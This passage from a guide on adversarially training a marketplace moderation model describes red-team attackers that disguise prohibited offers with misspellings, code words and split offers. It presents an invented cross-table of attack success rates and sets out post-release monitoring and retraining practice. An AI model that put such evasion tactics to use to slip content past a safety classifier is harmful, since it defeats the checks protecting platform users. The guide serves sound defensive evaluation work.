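Shadow mode also means that comparing the new moderator with the old one takes less work, because reviewers need to check only the posts on which the two disagree. The comparison should use the threshold the marketplace plans to use. Some harmless look-alikes rarely appear in ordinary traffic, so the team still needs a separate set of them.

### Reading a table of moderators and attackers

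Teams that train in rounds can test every saved moderator against every saved attacker and put the results in a cross-table. The table below is an invented example for the marketplace. Each of the first three moderators trained against a single attacker, whose figure is in bold. The fourth trained against all three. The fresh attacker trained separately against each finished moderator, as in the third test. All figures except those in the last column are attack success rates.

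| Moderator trained on | Misspelling attacker | Code-word attacker | Split-offer attacker | Fresh attacker | Harmless look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (round 1) | **8%** | 55% | 60% | 70% | 3% |
| Code words (round 2) | 48% | **9%** | 57% | 68% | 4% |
| Split offers (round 3) | 52% | 50% | **7%** | 71% | 5% |
| All three | 15% | 17% | 16% | 34% | 4% |
| Nothing (blocks every post) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

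The moderators in the first three rows have each overfitted to the attacker they had just practised on. Against that attacker, 8, 9 and 7 percent of attacks succeed, as the bold figures on the diagonal show. Everywhere else in those rows, about half or more succeed. If the team recorded only the result at the end of each round, it would see the diagonal figures and conclude that training was going well.

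The figures below the diagonal show whether later moderators still stop earlier attacks. The round 3 moderator lets through 52 percent of misspelled offers, although the round 1 moderator stopped nearly all of them. The figures above the diagonal show whether the attackers are finding new ways past the moderator. High numbers are normal there, because an early moderator was not trained against the later attackers. In a healthy run, the figures below the diagonal stay low while those above it rise. Qi and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. One of their later attackers succeeded 84 percent of the time against an early guardrail, while later guardrails resisted the earlier attackers better.

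The moderator trained on all three attackers is clearly the best choice of the four, although it looks worse than the others on the diagonal. Even so, the new attacker succeeds against it 34 percent of the time, about twice the 16 percent rate of the familiar attackers, so 34 percent is the better estimate of what a determined seller could achieve.

The bottom row shows why the last column is necessary, and Man and colleagues score every guardrail separately on harmless tasks for the same reason. They use a table like this during training to pick the opponents that expose each side's weaknesses. Its scenarios come from training, and measuring robustness takes new ones, so they froze the guardrail before testing it on four other benchmarks.

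### After release

Sellers will adapt even to a moderator that passes all five tests, and the marketplace's usual statistics may not show that they have. Suppose the moderator blocks 80 of 100 prohibited offers a day, and then sellers find a new disguise and it blocks only 50. Removals fall, just as they would if sellers had left. User reports help, but the buyers who understand a code word are the least likely to report it.

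Reviewers therefore have to check posts that the moderator approved. Like Kaushik and Hasan on Roblox, they can start with users whom the filter has already caught, who are probably the most likely to try new disguises. Suppose 9,910 posts stay up in a day, 50 of them are offers of tablets, and recently blocked accounts wrote 400 of the posts, including 30 of the offers. Reviewers would find 30 offers in those 400 posts, but only about one in 400 random posts from everyone else. The marketplace needs both samples, the first to discover new disguises quickly and the second to estimate how many offers come from sellers it has never caught.

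A language model can narrow the search further. Kaushik and Hasan used one to select 7,254 of 38,856 stretches of conversation for people to examine. This exposed harm that built up over several messages, which a filter reading one message at a time had missed. The model that makes the selection should not be the moderator or a closely related model, because it would overlook the same posts.

Four figures are worth tracking each week:

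- the share of sellers who get at least one offer through;
- the precision of removals, from a random sample of removed posts;
- the share of appeals that succeed;
- how often blocked accounts post again, and what they change.

A change in any of these does not always require retraining. If reviewers find one new code word, the team can add it to a list or a store of known attacks in a day, as long as someone first checks how many ordinary members use the word innocently. If precision falls because violations have become rarer, a new threshold may be enough. Retraining makes sense when sellers use a kind of disguise that the simulated attackers never produced, or when the share of sellers getting through stays above a limit that the team set before release. If the disguise is new, the team has to add it to the simulation before retraining, because more practice against the old attackers won't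 teach the moderator to recognise it.

There is little published evidence on how often platforms should retrain. In EvoHarmBench, most of the gain in attack success came within a few rounds of feedback, which suggests that sellers can adapt within days and that retraining on a fixed yearly schedule would be far too slow.

Each retrained moderator needs the full set of tests again, including the old attacks it may no longer catch. It also needs new held-out attackers, because the team will have used the previous ones to decide what to fix.
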